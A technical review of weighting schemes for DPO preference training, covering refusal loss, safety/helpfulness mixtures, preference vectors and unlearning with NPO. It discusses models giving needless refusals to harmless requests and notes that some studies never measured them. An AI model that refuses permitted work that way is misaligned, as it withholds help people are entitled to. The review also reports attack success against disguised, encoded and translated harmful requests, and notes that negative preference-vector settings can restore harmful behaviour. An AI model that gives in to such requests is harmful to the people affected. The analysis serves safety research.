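All this suggests that the most harmful pairs are those whose two responses look alike to the model. Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from their theory, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let S⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings across the tokens of the chosen response, and S⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

CHES = ⟨S⁺, S⁻⟩ − ‖S⁺‖²

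The first term is large when the two sums point the same way. The second term subtracts the chosen response's similarity to itself. The theory treats each hidden embedding as freely trainable and gives every pair of tokens its own coefficient. These coefficients were mostly positive in the models tested, so the score sets them all to one.

Despite these simplifications, the score predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues trained separate models on five groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, with the groups spaced from the lowest scores to the highest. Chosen responses gained probability in the groups with low scores and lost more of it as the scores rose. Two other measures of similarity did not predict displacement. One counted the edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the other compared only the final hidden embeddings.

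The score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, because most hidden embeddings have positive inner products with each other. For the refusal data, Razin and colleagues therefore replaced the sums with averages. They kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores, which is equivalent to giving the other 95 per cent a loss weight of zero. Refusals then became more common instead of rarer. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave similar results, but refusals fell again when they kept more.

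Adding a term that directly raises the probability of chosen responses also prevented the fall, though it increased refusals less than dropping pairs did. Training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of models avoided the problem without filtering. None of the four runs used a random 5 per cent of the original pairs, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from training on less data. However, the UltraFeedback groups were all the same size, so the choice of pairs clearly affects displacement.

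Most of the high-scoring pairs contained two refusals or two non-refusals. Training on either type alone lowered refusal rates about as much as training on everything. Removing only the pairs with two refusals would therefore fix only part of the problem.

Razin and colleagues varied how many pairs they kept but did not try intermediate loss weights. A weight of 0.1 on similar pairs would reduce their early influence, but in a long training run it might only delay the displacement, because the effect of fixed positive weights tends to fade. Razin and colleagues also point out that developers have used DPO successfully on many models, and suggest that displacement is often harmless in general instruction training.

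### Limiting the push on rejected responses

Dropping 95 per cent of a dataset is wasteful if a change to the loss can prevent the damage. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, start from the fact that DPO can satisfy a pair just by pushing the rejected response down. Their bounded loss limits how much this can achieve. It replaces the trained model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the trained and reference models:

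π_mix(y⁻|x) = λπ(y⁻|x) + (1 − λ)π₀(y⁻|x)

m = β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π_mix(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary DPO. When λ is 0, the mixture is just the reference model, so the loss trains only on the chosen response. When λ is 0.5, the mixture can't fall below half the reference probability, so reducing the rejected response's probability to zero would add only β ln 2 to the margin, or 0.07 when β is 0.1. Any further increase has to come from the chosen response.

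The bound also limits how far the chosen response's probability can fall. The margin starts at zero and stays at or above zero if the loss never rises. The chosen response's probability relative to the reference model is then at least as large as the mixture's, which is at least 1 − λ. With a λ of 0.5, the chosen response therefore stays at least half as likely as it was at the start. This proof covers a single pair. With many pairs, the total loss can fall while some margins become negative, so the guarantee no longer holds for every pair.

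The change multiplies the gradient of the rejected response's log-probability by an extra weight, λπ/π_mix, on top of the built-in one. With a λ of 0.5, this extra weight starts at 0.5. It falls to 0.09 when the rejected response is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.01 when it is a hundredth as likely. The probability of a whole response changes quickly. If each token in a 100-token response becomes 5 per cent less likely, the response keeps only 0.6 per cent of its original probability, and the extra weight is about 0.05 even with a λ of 0.9. On long responses, the bounded loss therefore soon resembles training on the chosen response alone, at most settings of λ.

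Cho and colleagues also justify the bound by arguing that DPO's updates grow without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. They differentiate with respect to that probability, but the growth cancels in the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, as it does in the similar argument about response length. It therefore does not explain DPO's failures.

In a sweep of λ with the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, every setting of the bounded loss beat ordinary DPO on both instruction following and school mathematics, and 0.5 was best overall. At that setting, the model scored 27.2 on the instruction-following test IFEval, compared with 25.3 for DPO, and 30.0 per cent on mathematics, compared with 27.5. With the seven-billion-parameter version, the IFEval scores were 74.3 for the bounded loss and 72.7 for DPO. Each result comes from a single training run,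 so gaps of two points are weak evidence for the exact best value of λ.

The better-known remedy adds a term that directly raises the probability of chosen responses. Razin and colleagues tested it, and the Llama 3 developers used it. Cho and colleagues calculate that with a beta of 0.1 and a coefficient of 1, this term pushes that probability up at least ten times as hard as DPO does. It also keeps pushing after DPO's built-in weight has become small. When they trained the small Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1 per cent of UltraFeedback, the added term moved it far from the reference model. The bounded loss raised the chosen responses' probability while keeping the model much closer to the reference.

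Cho and colleagues did not test refusals. Their bound would help protect the chosen answer when both answers in a pair are refusals. But it would do the same when both answers are harmful, so a developer would still need to remove those harmful pairs.

### Changing the balance during training

Wang and colleagues scale the two sides of the gradient directly. With s for the share given to the rejected side, the gradient for one pair becomes

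∇L = −2βσ(−m) [(1 − s) ∇ log π(y⁺|x) − s ∇ log π(y⁻|x)]

With the share s set to 0, training uses only the chosen response; 0.5 gives ordinary DPO, and 1 uses only the rejected response. Because s does not appear in the margin m, it changes how strongly training pushes on each response but not the rule for the built-in weight.

Wang and colleagues raised s from 0 to 1 during each run. They based this schedule on a test using the finished model's responses to a set of prompts. At earlier checkpoints, they checked whether a small step on each side of the loss would make those responses more likely. On prompts from a different dataset, the chosen side moved the model towards its final responses early in training, and the rejected side did so later. On unused prompts from the training dataset, the rejected side had no clear effect of this kind. Squeezing may therefore describe a single update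 correctly without predicting where a full DPO run will end.

The schedules worked well on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compared each model's answers after preference training with its answers before. Ordinary DPO won 72.1 per cent of comparisons with Qwen3-1.7B and 67.1 per cent with Llama3-8B. Several alternative schedules won between 83.6 and 87.9 per cent with Qwen and between 69.5 and 77.5 per cent with Llama, averaged over three runs each. These win rates are not corrected for length, so some of the gain may reflect longer responses.

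In a separate experiment, removing the rejected side early in training lowered the win rate, as did removing the chosen side late. Yet the schedule selected for Qwen ignores rejected responses for the first 100 steps and chosen responses after step 200. The experiment measured the effect of early removal at early checkpoints, so a temporary drop in win rate could still lead to a better final model. The schedule also doubles the weight on the remaining side, which the experiment did not. Runs with fixed shares, such as 0.25 and 0.75, would show whether the changing balance matters or whether one side needs more weight.

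These results also don't show how the schedule would affect refusals. If both responses in a pair are refusals, the early stage would raise the probability of the chosen one, which should be safe. The last stage would lower the probability of refusals without anything to maintain that of the chosen ones, which is close to the conditions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct stopped refusing.

### Separate weights for the reasoning and the answer

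The weights described so far apply to a whole pair or to one side of it. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, instead divide each response into its reasoning and its final answer. They fine-tuned models to write out their reasoning first, then examined the responses that still contained harmful content. In about 15 per cent of these failures, sound reasoning preceded an unsafe answer or faulty reasoning preceded a safe one.

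To build preference pairs, the fine-tuned model wrote five responses to each of a set of disguised harmful requests. GPT-4o then scored the harmfulness of the whole response, the reasoning and the answer, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Hu and colleagues paired responses whose overall scores differed by more than 0.5, with the less harmful one as the chosen response. If dᵣ is the chosen reasoning's score minus the rejected reasoning's score, and dₐ is the same difference for the answers, the weights and the loss are

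wᵣ = dᵣ / (dᵣ + dₐ), wₐ = dₐ / (dᵣ + dₐ)

L = −wᵣ log σ(βDᵣ) − wₐ log σ(βDₐ)

Dᵣ and Dₐ are the usual differences between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios, computed over the reasoning tokens and the answer tokens respectively. Suppose the chosen response has log-ratios of 0.1 for its reasoning and 0.2 for its answer, and the rejected response has 0.3 and 1.0. The differences are −0.2 and −0.8, so the reasoning gets a weight of 0.2 and the answer 0.8.

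These weights apply to separate losses for the reasoning and the answer, whereas the token weights in the X-ray experiment all fed into one margin. Separating the losses matters even when the two weights are equal. Suppose Dᵣ has reached 15 and Dₐ is still 0, with the beta of 0.2 that Hu and colleagues used. In ordinary DPO the pair's margin is 3, so the built-in weight on every token is only 0.05. With separate losses, the built-in weight on the answer is still 0.5, so the model can't satisfy the pair by improving its reasoning alone. A run with both weights fixed at one half would show how much of the benefit comes from separating the losses and how much comes from the harmfulness scores.

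The formula can cause problems when the safer reasoning and the safer answer are in different responses, which is the case it was meant to address. Say the rejected response has safe reasoning (0.1) and an unsafe answer (0.9), while the chosen one has doubtful reasoning (0.4) and a safe answer (0.1). The differences are 0.3 and −0.8, giving weights of −0.6 for the reasoning and 1.6 for the answer. The negative weight correctly favours the safer reasoning, but by increasing a DPO loss that has no upper limit. If the two differences nearly cancel, both weights become very large, and the published formula has no safeguard against this. Hu and colleagues report that multiplying both weights by a number below 1 helped to stabilise training.

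The scores also depend on how the judge's instructions are worded. When Hu and colleagues paraphrased the instructions, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.91 for answers but only 0.58 for reasoning. The weight on the reasoning is therefore much less certain than the formula makes it look.

### Attack success and general knowledge

Hu and colleagues tested plain harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 20 altered versions of them. The alterations change the writing style, add persuasion, encode the request or translate it into another language. Attack success is the share of requests that produce a harmful response, so lower is better. The researchers used MMLU, a general-knowledge test, to measure retained performance. Each cell gives the figures for fine-tuning on safety examples with written reasoning, then the DPO baseline, then Alignment-Weighted DPO.

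| Model | Average attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.6%, 9.1%, 3.4% | 44.1%, 41.5%, 45.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6%, 1.0%, 0.6% | 51.6%, 50.6%, 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4%, 1.0%, 0.8% | 58.9%, 58.0%, 58.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6%, 3.8%, 0.9% | 55.4%, 41.5%, 54.7% |

The base models had attack success rates of about 40 per cent before fine-tuning, so most of the reduction came from fine-tuning on reasoning, before any preference training. The weighted method had the lowest average rate for every model, but ordinary DPO did as well or better on several individual measures. With Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary DPO scored two points higher on MMLU. With Llama-2-7B, it was safer on plain requests, at 6.6 per cent against 8.4. It was also safer against persuasion and encoded requests, in each case for three of the four models, though most of these differences were below half a point.

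The large gaps for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B come mainly from translated requests. Ordinary DPO failed on 26.4 per cent of these with Llama-2-7B and 13.4 per cent with Mistral-7B, compared with 4.1 and 1.7 per cent for the weighted method. The weights may explain little of this difference, because the DPO baseline used different preference data and started from a model without written reasoning. One of the baseline's MMLU scores may also be a copying error, since its published averages and standard deviations for the two models are identical to two decimal places.

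Hu and colleagues also compared the two losses on the same data, with Llama-3.1-8B. Attack success was 1.83 per cent for ordinary DPO and 0.81 per cent for the weighted version, and MMLU scores were 57.7 and 58.3 per cent respectively. About four-fifths of the difference in attack success comes from encoded requests, where the rates were 4.3 and 0.1 per cent. On all other requests the rates averaged about 1.2 and 1.0 per cent, and on plain requests they were equal. The weighted loss may help against encoded requests, but this comparison gives little evidence of a general advantage.

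One of two further sweeps on Llama-3.2-3B multiplied both weights by 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. Attack success barely changed, staying between 0.57 and 0.69 per cent. An adaptive optimiser would produce this result, because it largely cancels a constant factor on the whole loss. The sweep kept the balance between reasoning and answer the same, so it does not usefully test intermediate weights.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had a far larger effect.

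| Learning rate | Average attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00000005 | 7.6% | 51.4% |
| 0.0000001 | 6.7% | 51.8% |
| 0.0000005 | 1.9% | 50.7% |
| 0.000001 | 0.6% | 48.5% |
| 0.000005 | 6.9% | 26.1% |

At the highest rate, the model scored close to chance (25%) on MMLU and also became less safe. Moving from the third setting to the fourth lowered attack success by 1.3 points and general knowledge by about two. In the main comparison, Hu and colleagues used the fourth setting for this model and the third for the others, which probably explains why only this model lost more knowledge than with ordinary DPO.

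### Needless refusals

A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so a safety test needs harmless requests too. Hu and colleagues did not measure needless refusals. MMLU can't replace that measurement, because few of its questions resemble harmful requests. A model could refuse to explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife and still do well on both measures in the table.

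WildJailbreak, the source of the disguised requests, also contains harmless prompts that look harmful, which are meant to discourage exaggerated caution. Hu and colleagues built their preference pairs from only the harmful prompts, and the refusal rates that Razin and colleagues report cover only unsafe prompts. The models trained on filtered pairs may therefore also have become more cautious with harmless prompts without the results showing it. Running them on WildJailbreak's harmless look-alikes could easily test this.

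## Combining safety and helpfulness data

Developers usually try to limit needless refusals by training on helpfulness data alongside the safety data. A simple way to balance the two is to set one loss weight for each dataset and apply it to every pair in that dataset, which avoids rating pairs individually.

### Weighting a dataset and sampling it more often

With k datasets, the mixture loss is

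L(θ) = Σᵢ αᵢ Σ ℓ(θ, z), where the inner sum covers every pair z in dataset i

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ is the DPO loss for one pair, and αᵢ is the loss weight of dataset i. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) describes two common choices of αᵢ. Setting every αᵢ to 1 pools the data, so a larger dataset has more influence. Setting αᵢ to 1/nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of pairs in dataset i, gives all datasets the same total weight.

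A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and draw pairs from one dataset more often. The average gradient matches that of the mixture loss, up to a constant factor, if the probability pᵢ of drawing from dataset i is proportional to αᵢnᵢ. With 30,000 helpfulness pairs and 10,000 safety pairs, tripling the weight of the safety pairs has the same average effect on a training step as drawing half of all pairs from the safety data.

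Over a run of 40,000 draws, training with the tripled weight uses each pair about once, while equal sampling goes through the safety data twice and covers only two-thirds of the helpfulness data. Weighting also wastes computation when some weights are small, because computing a pair's gradient takes the same amount of work whatever its weight.

Corrado and colleagues built an extreme case by combining 10,000 safety pairs with ten copies of a set of 250 coding pairs and treating each copy as a separate task. A method that draws equally from all 11 tasks uses only about 1,136 safety pairs in one epoch, however heavily it weights them. The share of non-toxic responses peaked at 90 per cent with weighting, but came close to 100 per cent when the method could sample the safety data more often.

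### A target loss for each task

AutoMixAlign adjusts the balance during training. It begins by using DPO to train a separate specialist model on each dataset, and records the specialist's loss on every pair. These losses become the targets for a single generalist model. If θᵢ stands for the parameters of the specialist for task i, the generalist's shortfall on a pair is

e(z) = max[ℓ(θ, z) − ℓ(θᵢ, z), 0]

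Corrado and colleagues call this the clipped excess loss. Training minimises the largest average excess across the tasks, so it concentrates on the task furthest from its target.

Suppose the safety specialist has an average loss of 0.20 and the helpfulness specialist 0.50. The table compares three possible generalists, ignoring the clipping of individual pairs.

| Model | Safety loss | Helpfulness loss | Total loss | Safety excess | Helpfulness excess |
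|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Minimising the total loss selects A, which performs poorly on helpfulness. Minimising the larger of the two losses selects C, because helpfulness has the higher loss in all three models, even though C has almost reached its helpfulness target. Minimising the larger excess selects B. No pair of fixed weights would select B, because it has a lower weighted loss than A only if safety has less than 44 per cent of the weight, and a lower weighted loss than C only if safety has more than 53 per cent.

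To find such a balance, the algorithm multiplies each task's weight by the exponential of its current average excess, then rescales the weights to add up to one. It also mixes in a small equal share, which keeps every weight at 0.05 or above when there are two tasks. If the weights start equal, model C's excesses of 0.20 and 0.01 would raise the safety weight to 0.54 after one step, and to 0.83 after ten steps if the gap between them stayed the same. One version of AutoMixAlign multiplies the loss by these weights, and the other uses them as sampling rates. The sampling version also divides each excess by the task's current weight, to compensate for tasks it rarely draws.

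Clipping also weights individual pairs during training. A pair has a weight of 1, and contributes its full DPO gradient, whenever the generalist's loss on it is above the specialist's. When the loss is below the specialist's, the pair has a weight of 0 and contributes nothing. Corrado and colleagues argue that reducing the generalist's loss below the specialist's brings no benefit and may lead to overfitting.

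### AutoMixAlign against fixed mixtures

Corrado and colleagues trained Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback for helpfulness and PKU-SafeRLHF for safety. They measured helpfulness with IFEval and AlpacaEval, and used Toxigen to measure the share of responses that are not toxic.

| Model | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Toxigen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 35.3 | 8.6 | 51.6 | 31.9 |
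| Helpfulness specialist | 42.5 | 17.6 | 36.1 | 32.1 |
| Safety specialist | 29.0 | 6.7 | 100.0 | 45.2 |
| Pooled data | 41.2 | 6.9 | 100.0 | 49.4 |
| Equal sampling | 44.2 | 15.5 | 99.9 | 53.2 |
| AutoMixAlign, weighting | 44.6 | 16.2 | 99.7 | 53.5 |
| AutoMixAlign, sampling | 44.6 | 16.9 | 100.0 | 53.8 |

The sampling version of AutoMixAlign beat equal sampling by only 0.6 points on average. All four mixtures scored almost 100 on Toxigen, so the differences between them come from the helpfulness tests. A harder safety test might have revealed a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

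The largest reported gain, 9.4 points over equal sampling, comes from an experiment that added a coding dataset and used different helpfulness data. In that experiment, equal sampling averaged 45.0, pooled data 51.0, and AutoMixAlign 54.4 with weighting and 53.2 with sampling. Equal sampling did better than pooling with two datasets but worse with three, so neither fixed mixture is a reliable default.

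Corrado and colleagues also tested the two parts of the sampling version separately on the three datasets.

| Average score | Ordinary loss | Clipped loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| Adaptive sampling | 51.4 | 53.2 |

Either part alone brought most of the improvement, and adaptive sampling added only about one point once the loss was clipped. A developer who has already trained specialists could therefore get much of the benefit by clipping the loss, without adaptive weights.

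Each result comes from one training run, but two almost identical procedures give a rough measure of chance variation. Clipping with equal weights was tested both as a variant of the weighting version and as a variant of the sampling version. The averages were 52.6 and 52.1, and the AlpacaEval scores were 9.7 and 13.9. A lead of 0.6 points with two datasets could therefore be due to chance.

Evidence is mixed on whether the weights need to change during training. Corrado and colleagues fixed the weights at their averages from an adaptive run. The fixed weights did almost as well as adaptive ones with weighting (an average score of 54.1 against 54.4), but worse with sampling (50.7 against 53.2). In theory, if the losses are convex, some set of fixed weights always leads to the same solution as minimising the largest excess. The adaptive method would then mainly be a way of finding good weights.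 It needs about twice as many training steps as one DPO run, but still takes less computation than testing many mixtures.

### Adding more safety data

Collecting more safety pairs also shifts the balance, but it adds new examples and lengthens training. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) mixed different amounts of safety data with about 260,000 general examples and trained two models with DPO. They measured safety on two public collections of prompts and on Bal-Safe, a set of 10,000 difficult queries from a search app. They measured general ability as the average score on 12 benchmarks in subjects such as reasoning, mathematics and reading.

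| Model | Safety pairs | BeaverTails | WildChat | Bal-Safe | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Before DPO | 95.4% | 80.6% | 53.8% | 67.3% |
| | 20,000 | 97.2% | 90.3% | 70.9% | 67.3% |
| | 60,000 | 99.3% | 95.2% | 77.6% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | Before DPO | 93.0% | 65.8% | 54.5% | 79.5% |
| | 20,000 | 95.3% | 84.7% | 69.9% | 79.3% |
| | 60,000 | 98.2% | 90.5% | 76.6% | 71.0% |

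Every safety score in this comparison rose with each increase in safety data, although Tan and colleagues write that adding safety data does not consistently improve safety. The first 20,000 pairs raised the Bal-Safe score by 15 to 17 points with almost no loss of general ability, while the next 40,000 raised it by only about 7 points and lowered general ability by about 8 points. The best amount for most purposes is probably nearer to 20,000 than to 60,000, though locating it would require testing intermediate amounts.

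Needless refusals may account for part of the loss of general ability. With 60,000 safety pairs, all 12 of Qwen's benchmark scores fell by 9 to 12 per cent of their original value. A model that refused to answer about one question in nine would show this even pattern, whereas forgetting would normally affect some subjects more than others. Llama's scores fell less evenly, so the explanation may not apply to both models. Counting refusals on the benchmarks would show how much of the loss they explain.

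Tan and colleagues separated prompts that express a harmful intention in ordinary words from prompts that contain an explicitly harmful or prohibited term. Safety scores on the ordinary-looking prompts improved little beyond about 3,000 training pairs of that kind, while scores on the explicit prompts were still rising at 100,000 pairs of their kind. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model must know each harmful term to recognise it, but can learn a general habit of declining malicious requests from fewer examples.

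They therefore chose a mixture of 10,000 explicit pairs, 3,000 implicit pairs and 1,000 that combined both. Trained on this mixture with ordinary DPO, Qwen scored 75 per cent on Bal-Safe and 80 per cent on general ability. It was almost as safe as the model trained on 60,000 pairs, without that model's loss of ability. Masking tokens that a reward model judged unimportant raised the Bal-Safe score to about 90 per cent.

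These results use a broad definition of "safety" that includes refusing to discuss politically sensitive events. In one published example, the safe response is to turn away a frightened person who asks for advice on self-protection but uses a racial slur. Some developers would count such refusals as failures, so the best amount of safety data for them would be lower.

### Trade-off curves from weighted DPO losses

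Training models at many weights and plotting their safety against their helpfulness gives a trade-off curve. The curve traces the Pareto front if, at every point on it, neither objective can improve without the other getting worse.

The same pairs often have both safety and helpfulness labels. In PKU-SafeRLHF, people labelled which response in each pair was more helpful and, separately, which was safer. Let w be the weight on the safety label and 1 − w the weight on the helpfulness label. If both labels favour the same response, w doesn't affect that pair's loss. If they disagree, the pair acts like two copies with opposite labels, so the weights have a lasting effect. That pair's loss is lowest when the margin in favour of the safer response is ln[w/(1 − w)], which rises smoothly from 0 when w is 0.5 to 2.2 when w is 0.9. If the safety and helpfulness data come from different prompts, there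 may be no such conflict, and the effect of the weights may fade as training continues.

In *COS-DPO*, Ren, Xiao and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of DPO losses but train one model for all weights. At each training step, the method draws random weights and passes them to the model through a trainable prefix to the prompt, so a user can choose any weights after training. On PKU-SafeRLHF with a seven-billion-parameter model, the resulting trade-off curve between safety and helpfulness was as good as that from separate models trained at 11 weights. The area covered, a standard measure of such curves, was 0.1689 for the single model and 0.1687 for the separate models. Training took about 2.4 hours instead of 26.

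These curves plot the DPO loss on test pairs, and they show that the objectives conflict. For GPT-2 the losses range from about 0.6 to 0.95, compared with 0.69 for an untrained model. At the ends of the range, training for one objective made the model worse on the other. The curves do not measure how often the model refuses or gives a harmful answer.

Ren and colleagues also point out that a weighted sum can reach the whole Pareto front only if the front is convex. Model B in the earlier example lies on a non-convex part, so no weighted sum can reach it. A developer who tries a range of weights may see the results jump from one kind of model to another, with no usable compromise between them.

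An earlier method, multi-objective DPO (MODPO), also learns from comparisons and needs a new model for each set of weights. Ren and colleagues tested it on ranking web-search results with five objectives. MODPO covered a smaller area than the plain weighted sum of DPO losses and took almost twice as long to train. Search ranking is too different from writing answers for these results to show how MODPO balances safety and helpfulness.

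### Reversals

A weight is easier to use if raising it reliably improves its objective. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) count what they call reversals, where an objective's average score falls even though its weight rises from one tested setting to the next.

LambdaMix uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The model generates eight responses to each prompt, reward models score them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and training favours the responses with the better weighted score. LambdaMix adds two small sets of trainable parameters, called adapters, to a frozen model. The weights that set how much each reward counts also set how much of each adapter to mix in.

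Karouzos and Aletras tested LambdaMix and several alternatives on four models, mostly at 11 settings from 0 to 1. Eleven settings give ten steps from one setting to the next for each of the two objectives, or 80 across the four models. The table gives totals for the reversals they report.

| Method | Reversals |
|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 5 of 80 |
| Interpolating between two separately trained adapters | 18 of 80 |
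| Preference vectors, built from DPO models | 28 of 80 |
| Stating the weights in the prompt | 30 of 80 |
| Three other methods that train one adjustable model | 38, 38 and 43 of 80 |
| Separate models trained at five fixed weights | 9 of 64 |

If a weight had no effect and the scores varied at random, about half of the steps would be reversals. The three other adjustable methods are close to that level, and their scores barely moved between settings, so their many reversals mean that the weight did almost nothing, not that it worked backwards. A fall of 0.001 also counts as much as a fall of 1. Three of LambdaMix's five reversals were in harmlessness on Qwen3-4B, where the score varied by only 0.3 over the whole range.

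The separate models are the closest match to training with fixed dataset weights, although they also used reinforcement learning. One in seven of their steps was a reversal, even though the steps were two and a half times as large as LambdaMix's. A developer who compares only two or three weights could easily encounter a reversal and draw the wrong conclusion about which way to change the weight.

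Averages can also hide reversals on individual prompts. When asked about manipulation techniques in marketing, one LambdaMix model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave answers with harmlessness scores of 10.6, 5.8 and 7.8 as the weight on helpfulness rose from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1, so the answer at equal weights was the least safe. On average, however, the model scored higher on both objectives at equal weights than all ten separately trained models.

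### Training separate models and combining them

Developers can also adjust the balance between safety and helpfulness after training. Corrado and colleagues took the helpfulness and safety specialist models from their two-dataset experiment and averaged their parameters in different proportions.

| Share of the helpfulness specialist | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Toxigen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.0 | 6.7 | 100.0 |
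| 25% | 36.8 | 8.5 | 100.0 |
| 50% | 39.4 | 12.2 | 100.0 |
| 75% | 44.0 | 15.7 | 78.2 |
| 100% | 42.5 | 17.6 | 36.1 |

The Toxigen score stayed near 100 up to an even mixture and then dropped steeply, so the useful settings lie in a narrow part of the range. Joint training with equal sampling produced a model about as helpful as the 75 per cent mixture did, with a Toxigen score of 99.9.

The linear approximation suggests why averaging works and why joint training can do better. Early in training, each pair's built-in weight is still close to one half, so the two datasets change the parameters almost independently. Adding separately trained changes in some proportion is then nearly the same as training on both datasets with those proportions as loss weights. Later, joint training can correct for conflicts between the datasets, which separate training cannot do, because a safety pair gets a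 larger gradient when helpfulness training has shrunk its margin.

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, extend the idea by also training models in the wrong direction. For each objective they train one DPO model on the original labels and another with the labels swapped, then subtract the second model's parameters from the first's. The difference is a preference vector, φ. The final model is

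θ = θ₀ + η₁φ₁ + η₂φ₂

where θ₀ is the starting model, φ₁ and φ₂ are the vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness, and η₁ and η₂ set their strengths. Changing a strength takes seconds and no training. When Liang and colleagues varied both from −1 to 1 on Llama-3.1-8B, the two scores moved smoothly in the expected directions.

The next table compares methods on the same model. Reward models produced the first two scores. The needless refusal rate is the share of harmless factual questions the model declined to answer.

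| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Needless refusals | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference vectors | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1% | 4 hours |
| DPO, putting safety first | 0.72 | −0.45 | 6.7% | 1 hour |
| BFPO, a DPO variant with a combined ranking | 0.74 | −1.59 | 6.5% | 1 hour |
| Safe-RLHF, reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 5.44 | 21.2% | 19 hours |
| Reward Soup, averaged reinforcement-learning models | 1.81 | 5.57 | 18.9% | 31 hours |

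Preference vectors improved both scores over the DPO baselines but led to somewhat more needless refusals. Part of the improvement may come from the vectors' greater length rather than a better direction. Liang and colleagues found that using both models for each objective worked better than using only the correctly labelled one, which scored 1.45 and 1.27. But the changes from the two models point in roughly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.7. If they are equally long, subtracting one from the other gives a vector about 1.8 times as long as either. A fair comparison would multiply the single model's change by 1.8.

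This flexibility has drawbacks. Two objectives require four DPO runs, and each additional objective requires two more. Liang and colleagues have no rule for choosing the strengths, and set both to 1 after a sweep on validation data. The vectors also interfere with one another. On a three-billion-parameter model, adding vectors for honesty and counselling skills lowered helpfulness from 1.39 to 1.01 and harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.67.

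Control was also much less reliable in the tests by Karouzos and Aletras, where preference vectors had 28 reversals. Three of their four models had already had extensive preference training, so further DPO may have changed them too little for the strengths to matter. Liang and colleagues started from models that had only basic instruction training and scored poorly on harmlessness.

An adjustable balance also creates a security problem. One of the four models has learnt to prefer the more harmful response, and anyone who can set the harmlessness strength to a negative value can reproduce its behaviour. Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings for harmful outputs before release and restricting them where necessary.

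## Removing memorised content when there is no preferred response

In safety training, a refusal can serve as the chosen response. But someone who wants a model to stop revealing a home address, or a publisher who wants it to stop reproducing a novel, can supply only the text to remove, so the preference pair that DPO needs has no chosen response.

Researchers call this task unlearning. They divide the data into a forget set, which holds the memorised texts, and a retain set, which the model should keep. Ideally, unlearning would produce the same model as training without the forget set, but retraining a large model after every removal request is too expensive. Benchmarks supply the forget set, but Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) point out in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that in practice a person who wants a song removed may not know which training documents contain it. They found that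 the choice of texts for the forget set affects both what the model can unlearn and what else it loses.

### Deriving NPO from DPO

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by lowering the log-probability of each text in the forget set. It has no natural stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, took a stopping mechanism from DPO. They treated each memorised text as a rejected response and deleted the chosen response's log-ratio from the margin. If r is the log-ratio of the memorised text, the margin is then −βr, and the loss for negative preference optimisation (NPO) is

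L = −(2/β) log σ(−βr) = (2/β) log(1 + e^(βr))

The constant 2/β makes the gradient start at the same size as in gradient ascent. Differentiating gives

∇L = W ∇ log π(y|x), where W = 2σ(βr) = 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β)

W is twice DPO's built-in weight. Gradient ascent has the same gradient with W fixed at 1, and NPO reduces to gradient ascent as beta approaches zero. The table shows both weights for a text of 50 tokens with beta at 0.1.

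| Probability of the text, relative to the start | Average fall per token | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 37% | 1 | 0.18 |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 60% | 1 | 0.02 |

The difference grows with training. Suppose the gradient of the text's log-probability keeps a constant size. After 10, 100 and 1,000 units of training time, gradient ascent has changed the log-ratio by −10, −100 and −1,000, while NPO has changed it by −7.9, −29 and −53. Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for logistic regression, where the parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO. NPO slows the damage but can still cause it, because its updates never stop completely.

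### Results on invented authors

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on all the authors and then tried to remove 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them. Because the authors are fictitious, the model can't have learnt about them anywhere else, and a model retrained without the removed authors is an exact standard of comparison.

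TOFU's forget quality is the p-value of a test comparing how strongly the unlearned and retrained models favour true answers over false ones. Zhang and colleagues counted a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Model utility combines nine scores on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. When 10 per cent of the authors had to be removed, only NPO with an added loss on the retain set passed the threshold and kept most of the model's utility.

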